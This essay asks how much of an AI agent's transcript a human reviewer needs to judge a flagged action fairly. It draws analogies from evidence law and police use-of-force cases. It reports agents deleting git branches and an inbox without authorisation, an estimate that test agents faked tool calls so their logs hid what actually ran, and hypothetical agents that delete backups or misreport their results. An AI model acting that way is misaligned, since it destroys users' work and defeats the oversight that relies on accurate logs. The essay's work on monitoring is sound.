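# How much of an AI agent's transcript a human reviewer needs to judge a flagged action fairly

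## Transcripts, flagged actions and the reviewer's task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It runs commands on a computer, opens files, searches the web or sends email, and each result feeds into its next call. The software around the model keeps a full log of the run, called the transcript. When an action in the transcript looks wrong, a rule, a person or an automated judge (a second language model that classifies actions as acceptable or not) flags it, and a human reviewer gives a verdict on it.

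The reviewer usually sees only part of the transcript, called the review window. A whole transcript can take days to read and a single line can be impossible to interpret, so somebody has to choose a window between those extremes. The choice of window can change the reviewer's verdict.

### What a transcript contains

The unit of review is the step, meaning one tool call by the agent and the output it received. The transcript also contains the user's messages and the agent's own prose. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a standard file format for these records, labels each entry as coming from the system (standing instructions from whoever set the agent up), the user or the agent. An agent entry can hold a message to the user, private reasoning, tool calls with their arguments, and "observations", which are the tools' outputs. In Harbor's worked example, a user asks for Alphabet's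 share price, and the agent's entry holds its reasoning, a call to a search tool and the price that the tool returned. The entry is labelled "agent" even though the price in it came from the tool.

A reviewer needs to know who wrote each part of a transcript, and file formats do not always make that easy to tell. The instructions for an automated judge in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) divide the transcript by author. The agent produces private reasoning, visible text and tool calls, and everything it receives is marked "from the user" or "from a tool". Text marked "from a tool" may still be an error message, a stranger's web page, or a note that the agent itself saved an hour earlier.

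The "user" label in a transcript can also mislead. When one agent delegates part of a job to another, the first agent's instruction appears as a user message in the second agent's transcript. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out, the delegated work then looks fully authorised, though a person may never have asked for it.

People write very little of a typical transcript. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) presents 1,170 synthetic transcripts of agents developing research ideas. The median transcript has 134 messages, of which about 100 come from tools and 32 from the agent. The other two are a system message and a message from the user, and the user's message is the only direct evidence of whether the user authorised an action.

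A complete log may still not show what the model received. The harness, the runtime that assembles each prompt, sometimes runs short of room and compacts the conversation by replacing the early part with a summary and keeping the latest exchange. It may also drop old tool results. *Roller* (Valen Team, 2026) presents a system that stores the session log separately from the requests sent to the model, because a replay of the log can pair a response with a prompt that the model never received. A reviewer therefore has to distinguish what the user said from what was still in the agent's context when it acted.

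### Approval, review and investigation

People judge agents' actions at different moments, with different material to hand.

When an action needs approval, the agent proposes a tool call and waits for a yes or no before running it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way by default, and users accept 93% of the requests. The approver has to decide without seeing the call's output, but a refusal prevents the harm. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that do security testing, contrasts this with judging a finished transcript, which is useful for audits but comes too late to stop the action.

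A reviewer judges a flagged action after it has happened, with the output, the later steps and perhaps the user's reaction in view. The verdict can affect what happens next, including how other systems are tested, though it can't undo the action. Anthropic collected 52 real examples of agents overstepping their instructions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. If a verdict in a collection like that is wrong, systems tested on that example will be graded against the wrong answer.

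Incident investigators start from known harm and try to find out how it happened. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. Many of these ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers used AI agents for most of the reading, though they considered them often unreliable. They had trouble checking the results because snippets of reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. They also estimated that in over 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately faked tool calls so that the log showed one command while another ran.

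Investigators can go outside the transcript to deal with problems like these. The Decoder reported that METR wants them to be able to interview staff and rerun the models in similar situations. A reviewer with a queue of flagged actions can rarely do either, and so depends much more on the part of the transcript they are shown.

### Misses, false alarms and a fair verdict

A miss is a harmful or unauthorised action that the reviewer judges acceptable. A false alarm is an acceptable action that the reviewer judges harmful or unauthorised. Anthropic measures misses as a share of dangerous actions and false alarms as a share of benign ones.

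When violations are rare, even a reviewer who is usually right can condemn more acceptable calls than real violations. Caldwell and colleagues collected 4,897 tool calls, of which 7.7% broke the limits of the task. A reviewer who erred 10% of the time in each direction would catch about 339 of the 377 or so violations but also condemn about 452 of the 4,520 acceptable calls. A queue of flagged actions should hold a larger share of real violations than raw traffic does, if the flags are any good.

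Both errors are measured against a fair verdict, which is the one a competent reviewer would reach after reading the full record and judging the action by what the agent could have known at the time. The full record includes what happened after the action. Later steps can reveal a fact that was available to the agent when it acted, but a bad outcome caused by bad luck is not misconduct, and a harmless outcome does not mean the action was permitted. The definition is least precise about how much checking "could have known" requires of an agent.

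The labels in *ScopeJudge* come close to this standard. Five professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's consent, judged every call separately. Each saw the general policy, the user's goal and constraints, and all the earlier calls, outputs and reasoning. They were unanimous on 88.1% of the calls. On the rest, roughly one in eight, they disagreed despite having the same full history, so seeing more of the transcript would not have helped, and the nearest thing to a fair verdict is a majority vote.

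### The branch deletion

One case from Anthropic's incident log shows how the amount of transcript a reviewer sees changes the verdict. Programmers who use git, a tool for tracking versions of code, keep separate lines of work in branches. Local branches are stored on one person's machine, and remote branches on a server, usually one that a team shares. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete them.

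Suppose first that the reviewer sees only the command. It is destructive, and nothing the reviewer can see authorises it, so any judgment is a guess. A cautious reviewer condemns it, while one who knows that teams routinely prune old branches may let it pass.

A reviewer who also sees the request could easily clear the deletion, because the agent appears to have done what the user asked by removing old branches. Anthropic would block it because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

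If the user had written earlier in the session, "Don't touch anything on the shared server until the release is out," the action would be unauthorised because the user had ruled it out. This message is invented for illustration and is not in Anthropic's log.

In this version, the middle window was the most misleading. The cautious reviewer reached the right verdict after seeing only the command, switched to the wrong one after seeing the request, and returned to the right one only after seeing the earlier message. Adding context does not steadily make the verdict more accurate, because accuracy depends on which piece is still missing.

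The missing part of the transcript can also show that the agent did nothing wrong. Suppose the user's earlier message had been "The server is full of merged branches from last year, and those can go too." If the command matched only those branches, it did what the user wanted, and the cautious reviewer was wrong to condemn it.

The invented limit has a real counterpart. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest what to delete from an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting. In Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run on a test inbox for weeks without trouble.

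The deletions were unauthorised whatever the cause, because Yue had given the instruction and never withdrew it. But a reviewer with only the session log would probably conclude that the agent had defied an order it could see, rather than that the harness had dropped the order. Yue's screenshot shows three more orders to stop, sent between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while the commands kept running. A record of the requests sent to the model could show whether those messages reached it before its next calls, but the screenshot can't.

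### Reading time

At an average reading speed, a reviewer would need nearly 16 hours to read a full transcript of 300,000 tokens. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so the transcript has about 225,000 words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and put the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, the transcript takes 945 minutes to read.

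Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so reading this transcript would take between 12.5 and just over 21 hours. Even at 1,000 words a minute, it would take three hours and 45 minutes, and reading faster than that severely reduces understanding.

These figures are probably too low for real transcripts because they assume prose, and logs and code take longer to read. Brysbaert found that longer words lower the reading rate, and a transcript is full of file paths, identifiers and error dumps. The conversion from tokens to words is also only approximate for ordinary English.

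Many transcripts are shorter than 300,000 tokens. In the collections that *TrajLong* (2026) describes, coding transcripts average about 83,000 tokens and search transcripts about 66,000. Guo reports a median of 110,815, including formatting, and a maximum of 255,865. At the reading rate for prose, the average coding transcript still takes more than four hours, so a reviewer reading them in full would finish fewer than two in an eight-hour day. The Hugging Face transcripts are much longer, and each million tokens takes about 52 hours to read.

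### The window as a function

Caldwell and colleagues have a notation that makes the choice of window precise. They write the transcript before step $k$ as

$$\tau_{<k} = (u, (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_{k-1}, o_{k-1}))$$

where $u$ is the user's message, $a_i$ is the agent's $i$-th tool call and $o_i$ is the output of that call. In a long session $u$ has to stand for every message the user sent before step $k$, and the agent's prose can travel with the call it introduces. The action under review is $a_k$. The review window is then

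$$W_k = \varphi(\tau_{<k}, a_k)$$

where $\varphi$ is a function that takes the earlier transcript and the proposed action and returns what the reviewer sees. In the branch case, the narrowest $\varphi$ returns $a_k$ alone, a wider one returns the latest request and $a_k$, and the widest returns all of $\tau_{<k}$ with $a_k$. Facts from outside the transcript, such as who owns the branches, have to come in as a separate addition to $W_k$.

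The inputs to $\varphi$ exclude the output $o_k$ and everything after it. These do not exist yet when an approver decides. They do exist when a reviewer examines a flagged session, but leaving them out prevents the reviewer from judging the action by its outcome. It also means the reviewer may not learn what the call did, for instance whether the server accepted the deletion. When the verdict depends on that, $o_k$ has to be included as an added fact.

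A window is good enough for an action if the reviewer would give the same verdict after reading the full transcript. The reversal rate of $\varphi$ is the share of verdicts, over many actions, that change on a full reading. If $\varphi$ returns the entire transcript, its reversal rate is zero by definition, but at 300,000 tokens the reviewer needs two working days per verdict. If it returns only $a_k$, the reviewer needs a few seconds but has to guess in the branch case.

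## What the law requires when only part of a record is shown

Courts have dealt with partial records for centuries, because a lawyer who quotes a letter or a confession tends to pick the lines that help their case. American evidence law has a rule for correcting misleading quotations at trial, where an opponent can object. It has other rules for hearings where the judge hears from only one side, which is closer to reviewing a flagged action. The trial rule is better developed, though, because judges have applied it to many real excerpts and had to decide which omissions mattered.

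### Rule 106 and the sold gun

Federal Rule of Evidence 106, known as the rule of completeness, applies in United States federal courts. Under the current text published by the U.S. Courts, if a party introduces all or part of a statement, the opposing party may require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, that "in fairness ought to be ...".

*Evidentiary Irony and the Incomplete Rule of Completeness* (Capra and Richter, 2020) illustrates the problem with a murder trial. A police officer testifies that the defendant admitted buying the gun used in the killing, but leaves out that the defendant also said he had sold it months before the murder. The testimony is accurate, but a reasonable juror would take it to mean that the defendant admitted owning the gun at the time of the murder. Under Rule 106, the defence can introduce the part about the sale. The jury can then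 judge the full admission, though it may still think he lied about the sale.

Rule 106 also lets the defence interrupt to bring up the sale, rather than wait for cross-examination or its own case as it normally would. The original drafters reasoned that quoting out of context misleads, and that correcting the impression later in the trial is often inadequate. By then, the jurors may have formed their view of the case from the part they heard. Judges can still let a party complete a statement later if that works better.

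Until December 2023, the man with the gun could have lost on either of two technical grounds. The old rule covered only written and recorded statements, and he had confessed aloud. The rest of his confession could also have been excluded as hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, but an exemption lets prosecutors use a defendant's own words against him. Defendants can't use that exemption to introduce their own words, so a prosecutor could quote half a confession and then object to the other half.

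Capra and Richter describe one such case, *United States v. Adams* (2013). Prosecutors accused a state judge of conspiring to buy votes and helping to appoint corrupt election officials. They played a recording in which a witness told the judge that a grand jury had asked whether he had appointed her as an election officer. He laughed and asked whether he had, and she answered yes. The prosecutors cut his reply that he didn't really have any authority to appoint anybody. The appeals court agreed that they had presented the recording unfairly, but held that its precedents on hearsay left the defendants with no remedy.

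The amendment removed both obstacles. *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023) reprints the drafting committee's explanation that a party who presents a distortion forfeits the right to object to the correction. Unrecorded statements are now covered too, but whoever wants to add one must produce evidence that somebody made it. A judge can still exclude the addition if the trouble of proving it substantially outweighs its value. Some state rules still have the old limits. According to the comment in Pennsylvania Courts' *Rule 106. Remainder of or Related Writings or Recorded Statements* (2025), the state's version covers only written or recorded statements and does not address hearsay.

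Unrecorded statements also matter in agent review. A user may have approved a deletion by phone or in a team chat that never entered the transcript. The reasoning behind the amended rule suggests that the reviewer should hear about that approval, provided someone can show that the user gave it before the agent acted.

The committee also distinguished two uses of a completing statement, which helps with tool outputs too. Sometimes it matters only that a person heard the statement before acting, whether or not it was true. In the gun case, the statement must be true, because the sale corrects the impression only if it took place. Suppose an agent deletes a branch after a tool reports that the branch has been merged. To judge whether the agent acted reasonably, the reviewer needs to know that it received this report, but to judge whether the deletion destroyed anybody's work, the reviewer needs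 to know whether the report was correct. If the review window includes the output but nothing that verifies it, the reviewer can judge only whether the agent acted reasonably.

### Which omissions count

According to the federal committee's 2021 report, reprinted by the Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence in its *Agenda* (2025), Rule 106 allows an omitted passage to be added only when a party has created a false impression of a statement and the passage corrects it. An omitted passage can be relevant, and even contradict the quoted one, without meeting that test.

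In *United States v. Haddad* (1993), a gun-possession case that Capra and Richter discuss, police found a pistol near some marijuana in the defendant's apartment. He told an officer that the marijuana was his but that he knew nothing about the gun. At trial the officer repeated only the admission about the marijuana, to suggest that a man who knew about the drugs must have known about the gun near them. The appeals court held that the jury should have heard the denial too.

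In *United States v. Williams* (2019), police found a loaded gun in the console of a rental car. Williams, the driver, first denied knowing about it, then admitted it was his and signed a sworn statement. The jury heard only the confession. The appeals court upheld the omission because the denial did not explain or modify the confession. Williams had given two incompatible answers, whereas Haddad's denial changed what his admission meant.

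The same test applies to the branch deletion described earlier. The user's hypothetical instruction to leave the shared server alone would limit what "clean up old branches" authorised, so it would have to be shown with the request. If the agent had also refused to delete an unrelated file forty steps earlier, Rule 106 would not require showing that refusal, because it reflects well on the agent but doesn't change what the request meant.

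Judges word the test differently. A much-quoted version from *United States v. Castro* (1987) requires a court to admit the omitted part if it is needed to explain the part already admitted, put it in context, avoid misleading the jury, or ensure a fair and impartial understanding. The last condition could cover almost anything. Other courts admit only what is relevant to an issue in the case and necessary to clarify the part already shown.

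*Two Rules of Completeness* (Bouck, 2025) traces this variation to two English decisions. In *The Queen's Case* (1820), the judges said that if one side quoted a party's words, that party could introduce everything else he said in the same conversation that related to the subject of the lawsuit. In *Prince v. Samo* (1838), the court allowed only what would qualify or explain the quoted words. American courts have mostly preferred the narrower rule, but the broader one survives in some places. Georgia lets a party introduce the whole of an admission and all the conversation connected with it, and military courts have a similar rule for confessions.

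In some ways, common-law judges allowed more than the 1975 federal rule did. They let a party complete spoken statements as well as written ones, and most admitted the rest of a statement even if it was hearsay. In *Rosenberg v. Wittenborn* (1960), a California case about a road accident, a police officer testified that a driver had admitted going through a red light at about 30 miles an hour. The appeals court held that the jury should also have heard the driver's explanation, given in the same conversation, that his brakes had failed. But common-law judges were stricter about timing and usually made the opponent wait their turn to introduce the rest.

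Common-law courts also had to decide whether the completeness principle covers actions as well as words. New York's draft Field Code of 1850 covered both. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence, limited the principle to words because he thought one act is rarely so bound up with others that showing it alone would mislead. That may be true of most human conduct in court, but it is doubtful for agents. An agent might copy a folder to a backup drive, compare the two copies and then delete the original. The deletion looks like destruction of data unless the reviewer also sees the two earlier steps, which make it look like routine housekeeping. Much of a transcript consists of commands that depend on each other in this way, so a completeness test for agents has to cover actions.

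Wigmore is more helpful on where an excerpt should begin and end. He wrote that the unit to consider is "the whole of thought", meaning as much as the speaker needed to express one distinct idea, rather than a line, paragraph or page. He admitted that no fixed test could identify that unit. A review window of the ten steps before the flagged action has the same weakness as a page, because its starting point is set by a count rather than by content. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court addressed the separate question of how far back a court must look when it judges a police shooting.

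Capra and Richter think the narrow test is right, while Bouck argues for the broad one, partly on historical grounds. When the federal rule was being drafted, the Justice Department wanted to limit additions to the "same document" and the "same subject matter", and the drafters refused. Bouck takes this as a sign that "fairness" reaches at least as far as the old broad standard. The inference is weak as an account of current federal law, because the committee restated the narrow trigger when it amended the rule in 2023. But the drafters were sensible to refuse the "same document" limit, and their refusal matters for agents because the message that explains an action may be in an earlier session or in another agent's transcript.

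The narrow test works at trial partly because a defendant who can't add a passage under Rule 106 can still cross-examine the officer and call his own witnesses. Someone reviewing a flagged action usually sees only the window, and nobody presents the other side afterwards. If the window leaves out evidence that is merely relevant, such as a sign that the agent knew who owned the branches, the reviewer will usually never see it. So the narrow test sets the minimum a window must include, and a fair window will often need more.

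Showing the whole record takes more reading time and can also be unfair to the person being judged. Bouck describes *United States v. Williston* (2017), a murder case in which prosecutors played clips from a videotaped interview to show that the suspect's expressions were unnatural and remorseless. The trial judge refused to admit other clips in which he cried, but offered to play the whole video. The defence declined because the rest contained statements that would have hurt his case. A full transcript can similarly prejudice a reviewer against an agent if it includes an unrelated blunder when the reviewer is supposed to be judging one deletion.

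### The widower's letter

An excerpt can misrepresent a document even when every quoted sentence is accurate and complete. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988) concerned a Navy training plane that crashed in Alabama in 1982, killing the instructor, Barbara Rainey, and her student. Her husband John, also a Navy flight instructor, investigated the crash and wrote a letter arguing that the most probable cause was a loss of engine power. He and the student's widow then sued the manufacturer, which blamed pilot error.

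The manufacturer's lawyer called John Rainey as a witness and asked about two passages in the letter. Rainey agreed that he had written that his wife tried to cancel the flight, partly because her student was tired, and that either she or the student had turned hard right when another plane came unexpectedly into view. His own lawyer then asked whether the letter also gave loss of power as the most probable cause, but the trial judge stopped the question, ruling that it called for an opinion. The jury found for the manufacturer.

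The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to cut off the questioning. Jurors could easily have concluded that Rainey did not believe in the engine failure when he wrote the letter and had come up with it later for the lawsuit. The justices reasoned that if only another passage of a document can prevent a distortion, that passage is relevant and therefore admissible under the ordinary rules on relevant evidence. They did not decide whether Rule 106 applied.

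The letter's main conclusion corrected the impression that the two passages together gave of the whole letter, though it did not change the meaning of the sentence about the tired student. An excerpt from a long transcript can mislead in the same way. A reviewer shown two alarming commands out of three hundred, each quoted exactly, may still conclude that the agent spent its session attacking a server it had been asked to repair.

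A parallel rule covers depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial and a reporter takes down every word. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 32(a)(6), if one party offers part of a deposition, the other may require it to introduce "other parts that in fairness should be considered with the part introduced". Rule 106 largely restates this older rule. A deposition is more like an agent's transcript than a remembered confession is, because it is one continuous record with numbered lines, and both sides have a copy. The two sides seldom dispute what the witness said, though they can argue about which parts to show.

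Lawyers usually settle arguments about which parts of a record to show before the trial. One side lists the pages and lines it intends to use, and the other responds with a second list, called counter-designations. The judge then has to read only the passages that at least one side considers important. The same exchange would suit agent transcripts, but there is nobody to make the second list.

### When the judge hears one side

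Some hearings, called *ex parte* hearings, take place with one party absent. For example, a business may ask for an emergency order to stop a former employee from selling its data, and the judge may have to decide before the employee can be reached. At an ordinary trial, a lawyer may not lie but can leave unhelpful facts for the other side to find. In an *ex parte* hearing, the other side is not there to find those facts and raise them with the judge.

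*Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge in an ex parte hearing depends wholly on the one lawyer present for the facts. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(d) therefore changes the lawyer's duty by requiring the lawyer to tell the court all the material facts the lawyer knows that will help it reach an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". The Nebraska Judicial Branch has adopted the rule in the same words.

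A reviewer depends in the same way on whoever selects the excerpt. If the automated judge that raised the flag also selects the excerpt, it is in the position of a lawyer appearing without opposing counsel. The obvious remedy is to give it that lawyer's duty, by requiring it to include the entries that count against its flag as well as those that support it.

The lawyer's duty is hard to apply to a program because it covers only facts that the lawyer knows. A program that searches a transcript for the name of the deleted branch will miss a message about "the shared server", and could still accurately report that it had withheld nothing it had found. A program's duty therefore has to include searching, and telling the reviewer what it searched for and which parts of the transcript it covered. Because a program can't face professional discipline for hiding a fact, as a lawyer can, somebody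 also has to check its excerpts against full transcripts.

### Putting the omitted facts back

American courts have a way of doing that check for search warrants. To get a warrant, a police officer gives a judge a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and the judge decides from it whether there is probable cause for the search. The suspect is not there and usually doesn't know about the request.

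In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed defendants to challenge the truth of a warrant affidavit after the search. A defendant must first make a substantial showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the finding of probable cause depended on it. If the defendant then proves the allegation at a hearing, the court disregards the false material. If the rest of the affidavit does not establish probable cause, the warrant is void and the prosecution cannot use the evidence from the search.

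The *Franks* test removes false statements from a warrant affidavit. Lower courts extended it to omissions by adding the omitted facts and considering whether the corrected affidavit would still have justified the warrant. In *United States v. Stanert* (1985), the affidavit mentioned an explosion at the suspect's house but not that he had bought the house and moved in only afterwards. The appeals court concluded that the corrected affidavit would not have supported the warrant and sent the case back for a hearing. In *United States v. Colkley* (1990), a robbery case, the officer had not mentioned that eyewitnesses failed to pick out the suspect's photograph. Another appeals court added that fact and still found probable cause, so the omission did not invalidate the warrant.

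The put-back test carries over easily to review windows. Let $V(W)$ be the verdict a competent reviewer would give on window $W$, and let $M$ be the omitted material. The omission matters if

$$V(W \cup M) \neq V(W)$$

When $M$ is the entire rest of the transcript, a case that meets this condition counts towards the reversal rate.

Some features of the legal test should not carry over to transcript review. Courts require the omission to be deliberate or reckless because the remedy can free a guilty person, and they do not want to impose it for an honest mistake. But a review window can mislead even when nobody is at fault, and text cut off at a length limit does as much damage as text hidden on purpose. Courts also consider only omissions that would have defeated the warrant. A review window can mislead in the agent's favour too, so a change of verdict in either direction has to count.

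Omitted facts should be restored together, because adding them one at a time can lead to the wrong verdict. Suppose a reviewer sees only the request to clean up old branches and the delete command, and condemns the deletion. One missing entry is the user's message that merged branches on the server can be deleted, which on its own would clear the agent. The other is a tool output showing that the agent's pattern also matched three unmerged branches. With both restored, the reviewer can see that the agent had permission to delete merged branches but also deleted unmerged ones, so the original verdict stands.

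The test's practical weakness is that somebody has to find the omission first. A criminal defendant has a lawyer, a strong motive to look and access to much of the police file. Even so, the *Colkley* judges worried about endless conjecture over scraps of information that an officer might have included. With agent transcripts, omissions that would otherwise go unnoticed can be found only by reading some transcripts in full.

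### Readers who see only the headline

Attaching the whole transcript to a short excerpt may seem to avoid the problem, since nothing is hidden. English libel law has dealt with a similar argument. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* sued over newspaper pictures that showed their faces on other people's bodies in pornographic poses. The article below explained that the makers of a computer game had made the images without the actors' knowledge. The actors accepted that anyone who read the article would understand this, but argued that many readers look only at headlines and photographs.

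The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled against the actors. The judges held that a publication has the meaning an ordinary, reasonable reader would take from the whole of it, and that the actors could not sue over what readers understood if they stopped at the headline. The judges based the publisher's liability on a reader who finishes the article, although they knew that many real readers don't.

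A link to the full transcript assumes the same imaginary reader, one who reads everything. Reading it would take hours, so few reviewers with a queue will open it and fewer will finish. The link may protect the people who made the excerpt from an accusation of concealment, but it does little for the accuracy of the verdict, which depends on what the reviewer read. Lord Nicholls, one of the judges in *Charleston*, similarly warned that newspapers that print defamatory headlines are "playing with fire", because an ordinary reader might not notice a correction further down or on a later page. A message that changes the meaning of a flagged command should therefore appear next to the command.

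*Charleston* is a better guide when the flagged action is something the agent wrote. A reviewer deciding whether an agent's closing report deceived the user should read the whole report before condemning its first line. Lord Nicholls's reservation still applies if the agent announced success at the top and mentioned the failed tests in the last paragraph.

### The missing opponent

Rule 106 depends on an opponent who knows the rest of the record and asks for it. According to an Arizona commentary, *Rule 106 Remainder of or Related Writings or Recorded Statements*, the opposing party objects, then the judge decides whether the excerpt distorts the statement, and then when to correct it. The most serious difficulty in applying the rule to agents is that a flagged agent usually has nobody to object on its behalf.

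Even experienced opponents can miss an important omission from a record. The jury in the Beech Aircraft trial also saw parts of the Navy's own report on the crash. The trial judge admitted a paragraph that gave the pilots' failure to keep a proper distance as the most probable cause, but the paragraph just before it, which left open a possible loss of engine power, was deleted. Loss of power was the widower's own theory, yet the U.S. Supreme Court noted that his side never objected to the deletion, at trial or on appeal.

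The user who gave the agent its task could fill the opponent's role. Users know what they meant, and they may be the only people who know about a permission given outside the transcript. But they have usually read very little of what the tools returned, and a user whose vague request led to lost work has a reason to blame the agent. It makes sense to ask the user about authorisation when the verdict depends on it, but it is unwise to rely on the user for anything else.

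The agent could also explain its own action. It produced the commands and can often find the relevant entry quickly. But its context may have been compacted since, and it is an interested party. Reviewers could let the agent point to entries in the transcript, as a lawyer does when making counter-designations, without treating its argument as evidence.

Reviewers might look for the missing context themselves, as judges do in legal systems where the court leads the investigation. They should be able to open the transcript and ask for more. But a misleading excerpt often looks complete, as the request and the command did in the branch case, so the reviewer has no particular reason to ask.

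The most workable candidate for the opponent's role is probably a second language model that had no part in raising the flag or choosing the excerpt. It would read the whole transcript and list the entries that might change the verdict, with a link to each. It should include entries that count against the agent as well as those in its favor, because there may also be nobody to challenge an excerpt that wrongly clears the agent. For example, a person affected by a bad deletion may not know about the deletion or the review.

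Such a model will make mistakes, as METR's investigators found with the AI agents that read for them. If it lists an irrelevant entry or misdescribes one, the reviewer can follow the link and dismiss it in a minute or so. Overlooking the one message that mattered is worse, because the reviewer sees a short list and may feel more confident than before. The model's list can therefore be used to add entries to a window, but an empty list is not evidence that the window was fair.

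## How far back a judgement of conduct must look

A person or model searching a transcript for missing context has to decide how far back to go. American judges have faced the same problem in lawsuits over police use of force, where they must also decide whether one action was reasonable. Ring (2026), in *Finally, a Fair Shot*, describes lower courts as divided over "how much context is enough". Some considered only the moment when the officer used force, while others considered more of the encounter.

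### Two seconds on a Houston highway

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) concerned a traffic stop over unpaid tolls. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, a police officer near Houston, pulled over a rental car driven by Ashtian Barnes. Barnes said he didn't have his licence with him and rummaged through some papers. Felix told him several times to stop rummaging and said he smelled marijuana. When Felix asked him to open the trunk, Barnes did so from his seat and switched off the engine.

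Felix then told Barnes to get out. Barnes opened the door but started the engine again. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill, shouted twice at Barnes not to move, and fired two shots into the car without being able to see inside. Barnes managed to stop the car and died at the scene.

His mother sued Felix for using excessive force. The trial judge and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, applied the moment-of-threat rule, under which a court considers only whether the officer was in danger at the moment that led to the shooting. Both courts took that moment to be the two seconds between Felix stepping onto the doorsill and firing his first shot. They ruled for Felix because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life.

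The choice of those two seconds mattered a great deal. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fomby and Fomby, 2026), filed by the mother's lawyers, reproduces the trial judge's timeline from the dashboard camera. Two seconds before the first shot, Felix is already in danger. A review that starts nine seconds before the shot also covers his order to the driver to get out, the engine restarting and his decision to jump onto the car. Starting nearly three minutes before adds the reason for the stop, a minor offence.

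In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges must consider "the totality of the circumstances", not only the final moment, and that this inquiry "has no time limit". Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the moment of the shooting will often matter most, because the court is judging the officer's choice at that moment. But earlier events affect how a reasonable officer would understand later ones, and can make a driver's ambiguous movement look threatening or innocent.

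Kagan's example was *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), in which police shot a driver whose car had almost stopped. The shooting is hard to justify from that moment alone, but the driver had spent the previous five minutes fleeing, sometimes at over 100 miles an hour, and was still spinning his wheels and reversing. The Supreme Court had upheld the shooting because a reasonable officer would have expected him to start fleeing again. Looking further back helped the police in that case, so it doesn't always favour the person suing.

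### The case for a fixed cut-off

Three other federal appeals courts had used a similar limit, according to the Fifth Circuit's later ruling in the same case, *Barnes v. Felix* (Higginbotham, 2025). There are reasonable arguments for a fixed cut-off. Officers know in advance what a court will examine, and judges can decide cases quickly. It also prevents a common kind of second-guessing, because a critic with a long enough record can nearly always find some earlier choice that would have avoided the crisis. Felix, for example, could have stayed on the road, or let Barnes go and traced the car later. His lawyers argued that an officer who makes a mistake doesn't thereby lose the right to defend himself.

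The same argument applies to agents. A rule that shows reviewers only the ten steps before the flagged action is easy to automate, takes minutes to apply and gives every reviewer the same amount to read. It also stops a reviewer from condemning a sensible deletion because of a clumsy decision 200 steps earlier.

But a cut-off is predictable only once somebody has decided where the critical moment begins, and in *Barnes* that decision settled the case. A cut-off can also remove the facts that justify an action, as it would have in *Plumhoff*. And it gives little protection against hindsight, which comes from knowing the outcome, because a judge who sees only the last two seconds still knows that the driver died.

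In *Barnes v. Felix*, the Constitutional Accountability Center, which supported Barnes's mother, also objects that the rule shields officers who use unreasonable force in crises they created.

The argument from speed is stronger for agents than it was for Felix. His whole encounter with Barnes lasted about three minutes, whereas a long transcript can take days to read. A reviewer can therefore sensibly start with a set number of recent steps, but having read that many is a poor reason to stop.

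### The same judge, twice

The Supreme Court declined to say whether, or how, a danger that an officer creates affects the reasonableness of the force used to escape it, because the lower courts had not decided that question. They had considered only the last two seconds, and so had never decided whether Felix's jump onto the car counted against him.

Agents can create their own emergencies too. Suppose an agent starts a job that fills a server's disk, then deletes a colleague's backups to keep the server running. The deletion looks like a rescue unless the reviewer's part of the transcript goes back far enough to show that the agent started the job. Reviewers don't have to settle the question the justices avoided, because if they see both steps, they can judge starting the job and deleting the backups separately.

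Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by three colleagues, agreed with the ruling and added a separate opinion about the dangers of traffic stops. He wrote that a driver who pulls away may be hiding a serious crime, and that every response open to the officer carries some risk. Letting the driver go or giving chase may endanger the public, and an officer who grabs the car may be killed. He urged judges to remember that officers make these choices in seconds.

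The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) criticises Kavanaugh for treating a failure to obey an order as flight. In the car chases the Supreme Court had considered before, drivers fled at 85 miles an hour or more. Barnes's car moved for about five seconds, and the record doesn't establish whether he pressed the accelerator. The comment also notes that the main opinion gave lower courts no further guidance on which factors to weigh.

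That guidance might have helped when the case went back to the Fifth Circuit, where Felix won again. In September 2025 Higginbotham, writing for the court, considered the whole stop and found the shooting reasonable. He reasoned that if Felix had stayed on the road, Barnes could have injured him with the car or started a dangerous chase in rush-hour traffic. Yet the same judge had written in 2024 that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if the law had let him consider all the circumstances.

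Fomby and Fomby complain that nothing in the case had changed between the two opinions. The facts were the same, but the later ruling repeatedly cites Kavanaugh's opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) declined to hear the case again in April, which left the later ruling in place.

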